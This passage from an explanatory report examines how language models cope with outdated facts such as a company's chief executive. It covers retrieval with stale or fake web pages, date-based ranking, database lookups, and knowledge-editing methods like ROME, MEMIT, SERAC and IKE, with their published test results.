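| Outdated | 65% | 64% |
| Outdated and related | 56% | 62% |
| All four kinds, web addresses shown | 43% | 43% |
| All four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34% | 35% |

Outdated pages alone lowered the models' accuracy by only about six points. The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses to choose between pages. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses of correct and fake pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The fake addresses were absurd, such as totally-real-news.info, so a real site with a false date would be harder to spot.

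### When the only page is an old one

An old page does more damage when no current page comes with it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They first asked each model the questions without any document. They then took the set *E* of questions that the model had answered correctly, and asked them again with one outdated document. The poisoning rate is the share that it then got wrong:

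*P* = (1/|*E*|) × Σ [ answer with the old document ≠ current answer ]

On the medical questions, a one-sentence document giving its year and the old recommendation caused Llama-3.1-8B to lose 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B to lose 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models did no better. Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers under that instruction, and GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of 83. GPT-5.5 did better in law, where it lost 12 of 46.

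Models followed current documents just as readily. When given the up-to-date version, six open models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions correctly. Models given a single document therefore tend to follow it, even if it is out of date.

These rates probably overstate the risk for web search, which usually returns several pages. None of the questions were about companies. The risk is greatest where the model already has the right name. If GPT-6 Astra has learned that John Furner runs Walmart, a search that finds only a 2024 profile of Doug McMillon could make it answer with McMillon instead. For Home Depot, an old page would only confirm the name the model had learned.

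In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the executive question, using Wikidata facts about countries, athletes, companies and other organisations. They asked models about the present and supplied a paragraph, written by GPT-4o, about an earlier holder of the post. They also tried the reverse, pairing a question about the past with a paragraph about the present. Across five models, with the dates in the questions kept the same, outdated paragraphs lowered scores by 18% on average and paragraphs that were too recent lowered them by 48%.

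Search can therefore make a model answer a question about the past incorrectly when it would have answered correctly from its stored knowledge. For example, a model asked who ran Home Depot in June 2025 could name McPhail because it found news from this November. Even correct and relevant documents don't always help, since in the Bloomberg study they narrowed the gaps in accuracy between markets but did not close them.

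### Dates, and dates on which facts expired

Putting a date on each document is the simplest remedy, and it helps a little. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o took its answer from a too-recent paragraph 15% of the time when the paragraph was dated and 40% of the time when the date was removed.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model can work out from dates alone that a document no longer applies. For each of 50 changes with a known date, they showed the model the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with the same question dated after it. In two further versions, they also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

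The score is the percentage of answers that are the old one while the document is valid, minus the percentage that are the old one after it has expired. A model that always switches at the right time scores 100 points, and one that ignores the dates scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
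| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The larger models almost always switched to the current answer once they were given the expiry date. But they had only two answers to choose from, so ruling out the old one left the current one. An assistant given the date Decker's term ended, 22 November 2026, still needs his successor's name.

Smaller models did not always act on the information. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When the researchers told it to follow the document, it still gave the outdated recommendation for 32 of the 53 questions they compared.

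Old web pages almost never include the date their information stopped being true, because their writers could not know it. The 2022 reports of Decker's appointment give his start date but no end date. Someone has to add the end date later, or the software has to get it from another source.

### Ranking by date, filtering and prompting

Ranking software can also favour newer pages. Ahmed and colleagues scored each document as

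0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions a replacement

Here recency is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest year in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. Hu and colleagues multiplied a relevance score by a weight that falls with age:

weight = 2^(−(*d*/365)²)

where *d* is the number of days from the page's date to the end of the year in question. The table applies both measures to four imaginary pages about Home Depot.

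| Date of page | Chief executive it names | Recency by year | Weight by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2014 | Craig Menear | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 March 2022 | Ted Decker | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 21 May 2026 | Ted Decker | 1 | 0.77 |
| 17 November 2026 | Richard McPhail | 1 | 0.99 |

The year-based measure treats the last two pages as equally recent. With the day-based weight, the May page would still rank first if its relevance score were about 30% higher. Both formulas lower the ranking of pages from 2022 much more than that of pages from six months ago.

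In Ahmed and colleagues' test, each question had one current document and two outdated ones. Ranking by date reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. For example, GPT-4o's rate on legal questions fell from 70% to 61%. The benefit nearly disappeared without dates, and the software never chose the current document when the dates were wrong. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with date-weighted ranking on all four mixtures of pages.

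Having the model pick out the relevant, current and trustworthy pages before answering worked better. On the mixture with fake pages and visible addresses, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43% to 58%. It did not help on outdated pages alone.

Prompting for the latest value is easier, but its effect is unclear. Hu and colleagues' standard prompt told models to use the dates to find the latest value that still held in the year in question. They did not test a prompt without that instruction, so their results show only that some errors remain when it is included. The wording "still held" matters because the newest page can report a change before it takes effect. Wenk's 17 November article was headlined "Home Depot CEO Ted Decker steps down", although Decker kept the post for six more days. A prompt that asked only for the newest name would have produced McPhail too early.

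Describing search results as current can also backfire. When Ahmed and colleagues labelled an outdated document "most current", without telling the model to follow it, Qwen2.5-7B's poisoning rate rose from 37% to 61%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate barely changed.

### Looking the name up in a record

An assistant can avoid much of this by looking up the position in a database that stores start and end dates. An ordinary program then compares the dates, so no model has to decide which article is newer. In a study of AI judges and replaced internet standards, Shah and colleagues used such a lookup as a baseline. With a complete record, it caught all 48 outdated citations with no false alarms. When the researchers deleted the replacements for 24 of them from the record, it caught none of those 24.

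A database lookup therefore works well unless a handover is missing, as can happen with Wikidata. To catch such gaps, an assistant could also search for company filings or announcements dated after the last recorded chief executive's start. None of these studies tested this combination on company leaders. If the two sources disagreed about Home Depot, the reply could name both Ted Decker, from March 2022, and Richard McPhail, from 23 November 2026 according to the company's announcement.

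## Can a single outdated fact be corrected inside the model?

Researchers can replace one name inside a model in a few seconds, but the edited model often fails to use the new name when a question depends on it indirectly. This technique, called knowledge editing, changes what a model says about one fact without retraining it. Most methods alter a small part of the weights. OpenAI could edit GPT-6 Astra this way, but its customers could not, because they have no access to the weights.

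### How a layer could store a fact

Each layer of a model has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part turns a token's activations into a list of numbers, *k*. It then multiplies *k* by a matrix of weights, *W*, and adds the result to the token's activations.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats *W* as a store of facts. For Home Depot, *k* would be a key that identifies the company, and *Wk* would be a value that later layers turn into answers such as "Atlanta" or "Ted Decker". Correcting the chief executive's name would then mean changing the value that *W* returns for that key.

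"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested where a model recalls facts by running GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The researchers then kept the noise but restored the original activations at one point at a time. Restoring them at layer 15, for the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward block recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

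These results support the idea that middle feed-forward layers help to recall facts, but they are weaker evidence about where to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier work showing that edits do not always work best in the places such tracing identifies.

### ROME, which changes one fact

Meng and colleagues built their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, on this picture. To replace Decker with McPhail, ROME would take three steps:

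1. **Find the key.** Run the model on short random texts that end in "Home Depot", and average the keys at the last token. The average is *k*\*.
2. **Find the new value.** Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Richard McPhail" after "The chief executive of Home Depot is". A second penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Home Depot is a" close to what it was, so that the company remains a retailer. The weights do not change in this step.
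3. **Change the matrix.** Adjust *W* in one middle layer so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\*.

The adjustment has an exact formula:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*Ŵ* is the new matrix, and *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the new value minus the old one. *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Its inverse, *C*⁻¹, makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys share. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column, Λ, multiplied by one row.

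Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), which is exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the formula adds this fraction of the same gap:

(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

If the fraction were 0.2 for the rival chain Lowe's, a fifth of the change made for Home Depot would also apply to Lowe's. A perfect edit would make the fraction zero for every subject except Home Depot.

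Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a harder test because the model has not already learned them. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with a paraphrase. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The test compares only two answers, so it does not show that the model would write the new one.

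ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. An edit to "The chief executive of Home Depot is" does not change how the model completes "Richard McPhail is the chief executive of", which needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not intend it for large-scale use.

### MEMIT, which changes thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits accumulates. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that ROME worked well for ten edits but deteriorated from 32. A group of 500 large American companies had 59 new chief executives in 2025 alone, which is more changes than ROME handled well in that test.

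Their replacement, MEMIT, calculates a whole batch of edits together:

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to a layer's matrix. *K*₁ has one column for each new key, and each column of *R* is a new value minus the old one. *C*₀ has the same role as *C* in ROME, but MEMIT multiplies it by a constant that sets how strongly to protect existing facts.

ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the total error over old and new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the methods and the reason MEMIT can edit a batch of facts in one calculation. For a single edit with key *k*, MEMIT moves the matrix's output a fraction *q*/(1 + *q*) of the way from the old value to the new one, where *q* = *k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*. If *q* is 9, the output moves 90% of the way. Protecting old facts more strongly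 makes *q* smaller, so the output moves less towards the new value.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

After MEMIT was used to edit 10,000 real facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After the same edits with ROME, it answered only 21.0% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. The MEMIT edits took about seven and a half hours, or 2.7 seconds per fact.

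### SERAC and IKE, which leave the weights alone

Two other methods keep new facts outside the model. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A small classifier *g* estimates the probability that a question *x* falls within the scope of each stored edit *z*. If β is the highest of these probabilities:

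- when β < 0.5, the original model answers *x*
- when β ≥ 0.5, a second, smaller model answers *x* after reading the best-matching edit

In the main version, *g* = exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the numerical representations of the edit and the question, so SERAC uses an edit only when *d* is below about 0.83. The classifier has to recognise that the Boris Johnson edit also determines the answer to "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". When SERAC uses an edit, the smaller, weaker model writes the whole answer. If the classifier matched a request to draft a letter to Home Depot's chief executive to an edit, that model would write the letter.

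*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt along with 32 worked examples chosen because they resemble it. Some examples repeat a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show a question that the fact should not affect. The table shows results for GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact statements.

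| Method | New answer ahead, original wording | New answer ahead, paraphrase | True answer still ahead, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2% | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 96.4% | 11.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |

The model applied the fact far too widely when the fact was stated on its own, and the worked examples corrected most of that. The same happened with OPT-175B, a much larger model, where the last column rose from 32.3% to 85.1%. Current chat models follow prompts better than these two did, so they probably need fewer examples.

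A prompt can hold only a limited number of facts. In *EVEDIT* (2024), supplying the new information in the prompt worked best for small numbers of edits but did worse than fine-tuning with 59 edits. Later versions therefore use retrieval to select which facts go in the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the method as using a frozen model and a retriever that chooses the examples.

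### A test on facts that really were outdated

Most of these results come from invented facts. Mousavi and colleagues instead used the outdated answers they had found with DyKnow, between 41 and 60 for each of four models, and tried to correct them with all four methods. Their score is the harmonic mean of *E*, the share of corrected answers to the original questions, and *P*, the share for paraphrases:

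score = 2*EP* / (*E* + *P*)

The harmonic mean falls sharply if either share is low. A method that corrects every original question but no paraphrases scores zero.

| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54 | 17% | 33% | 4% | 49% |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 48 | 4% | 77% | 36% | 18% |

After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the fourth model, Mistral 7B Instruct, produced only special tokens. IKE scored 92% on it. Mousavi and colleagues used settings designed for the version of Mistral without chat training, which may have contributed to the failure.

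MEMIT's 83% on GPT-J combines a score of nearly 100% on the original questions with 71% on paraphrases, so even in MEMIT's best case the model answered more than a quarter of the paraphrased questions incorrectly. ROME's poor results fit its earlier decline, which began at 32 edits, because Mousavi and colleagues applied 41 or more in a row without resetting the model. IKE's results are the strangest, because Llama 2 Chat scored only 18% even though the prompt already contained the right answer.

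These models date from 2019 to 2023. The score does not measure whether an edit damages other facts the model has learned. Few of the edits can have involved company leaders, because they make up a small part of DyKnow. Some of the facts may have been temporal conflicts, in which an edit only has to make the model prefer a name it has already learned.

### What else changes when a chief executive does

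An edit that makes a model answer "Richard McPhail" should also change its answers to related questions and leave its other answers unchanged. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with questions that test this. Home Depot can illustrate five of its six tests.

| What the test covers | Question | Right answer |
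|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which company does Richard McPhail run? | Home Depot |
| The new fact as a first step | Which post did Home Depot's chief executive hold before? | chief financial officer |
| The new fact as a last step | Who runs the company that bought SRS Distribution? | Richard McPhail |
| Other names for the subject | Who runs The Home Depot, Inc.? | Richard McPhail |
| Other facts about the subject | Who chairs Home Depot? | Ted Decker |

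The remaining test covers questions with several right answers. For example, after an edit that adds GMS to the companies Home Depot has bought, the model should still list SRS Distribution.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually installed the new fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better. Edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors, which suggests that edits about large companies may be more prone to them, since their chief executives appear in a great deal of text. Putting the new fact in the prompt scored best but still left many errors.

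A handover also changes facts that nobody could deduce from the edit. The model may still name McPhail as finance chief, and the edit does not supply a successor. The model will also need to be updated to include Ann-Marie Campbell as president. Asked who ran Home Depot before the current chief executive, it may still name Craig Menear, because the edit does not identify Decker as the predecessor. If each handover took four edits, the 59 appointments of 2025 would have taken 236.

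The wording of an edit matters too. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Parag Agrawal's promotion from Twitter's chief technology officer to its chief executive in 2021. An editor could change either the name that follows "The chief executive of Twitter is" or the job that links Agrawal to Twitter. Both edits express the same fact, but when the researchers used ROME to change relations in GPT-J, the new answer to the ordinary question outranked the old one in only 31% of cases.

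An edited model may only have learned to produce a certain word after a certain name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this with negation. The model tended to answer "Y" whether the edit was "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and whether the test sentence began "X is" or "X is not". If the same happened with Home Depot, the model would complete "The chief executive of Home Depot is not" with "Richard McPhail".

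### Larger models that reason before answering

The most recent evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared their method of training on background stories with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to disturb existing facts less. The table covers the same 38 realistic changes to Qwen3-32B. Their follow-up questions came from MQuAKE, a 2023 collection that tests whether a model can use an edited fact as one step in a chain of reasoning, as in "Who is the wife of the UK prime minister?"

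| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Follow-up question | Original question, reasoning first | Follow-up question, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 37.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 63.2% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 86.5% | 96.5% | 83.5% |

All three editing methods passed the simplest test but failed almost every follow-up question. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, most of the edits stopped working even on the original question, possibly because an edit affects what the model writes directly after a particular wording, and reasoning puts other text in between. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so this result matters more for them than the near-perfect scores on GPT-J.

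The edits also lowered accuracy on questions about unchanged facts, from 97.0% to between 76.3% and 85.9% without reasoning. On MQuAKE's larger set of implausible changes, models edited with the three methods answered 12–18% of the follow-up questions correctly without reasoning and 7–14% with it.

### Many edits, one after another

Companies change leaders throughout the year, so keeping a model current would require new edits every week. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily with both editing methods tested, ROME and MEMIT. A single bad edit with ROME could also cause a sudden collapse. MEMIT was more robust, and ROME forgot almost three times as many of the earlier edits.

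MEMIT's good result with 10,000 facts does not carry over to weekly maintenance, because it depended on calculating all the edits together. One workaround is to keep the original weights and recalculate the whole batch each time a company changes its chief executive. At 2.7 seconds per fact, 1,000 edits would take about 45 minutes on a model the size of GPT-J.

Gao and colleagues split the MQuAKE changes into five batches and trained Qwen3-32B on them in turn. With their stories and multi-step questions, the model's accuracy on earlier batches fell gradually but did not collapse. But five batches are few compared with years of executive handovers, and the method was fine-tuning rather than a direct edit to one matrix. O'Neill and colleagues saw much heavier losses when they taught a smaller model 20 facts one after another.

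### The case against editing

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that nobody should rely on direct editing to correct a model's factual errors. They warn that editing could reinforce the belief that models are trustworthy sources of fact. They prefer approaches with clearer aims, such as retrieval, which keeps factual memory separate from the model's skill with language, and attribution, which ties each statement to a source. They accept that editing helps researchers explain how models work, but want developers to avoid uses of models that depend on it.

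Mousavi and colleagues object to editing on practical grounds, because models forget other facts, tolerate only a limited number of edits and fail to update other facts that follow from an edit. Later results on reasoning and successive edits have strengthened all three objections.

Supporters of editing defend it mainly as cheaper and faster than retraining. Meng and colleagues note that retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, and Mitchell and colleagues want to make quick, targeted corrections after release. They also note that models do not always follow prompts, so prompting is not a complete alternative. But even MEMIT's developers warn against treating a language model as an authoritative source of facts, so the two sides disagree less about whether to trust models than about whether better editing methods are worth pursuing.

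Editing is attractive for facts about company leaders mainly because, after a successful edit, an assistant could put McPhail's name in a letter without searching for it. But drafting a letter uses the fact indirectly, and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did worst on indirect uses. Whoever makes the edits also needs an up-to-date list of handovers. With that list, a business could instead have a program check each draft for the names of former chief executives, without changing the model.
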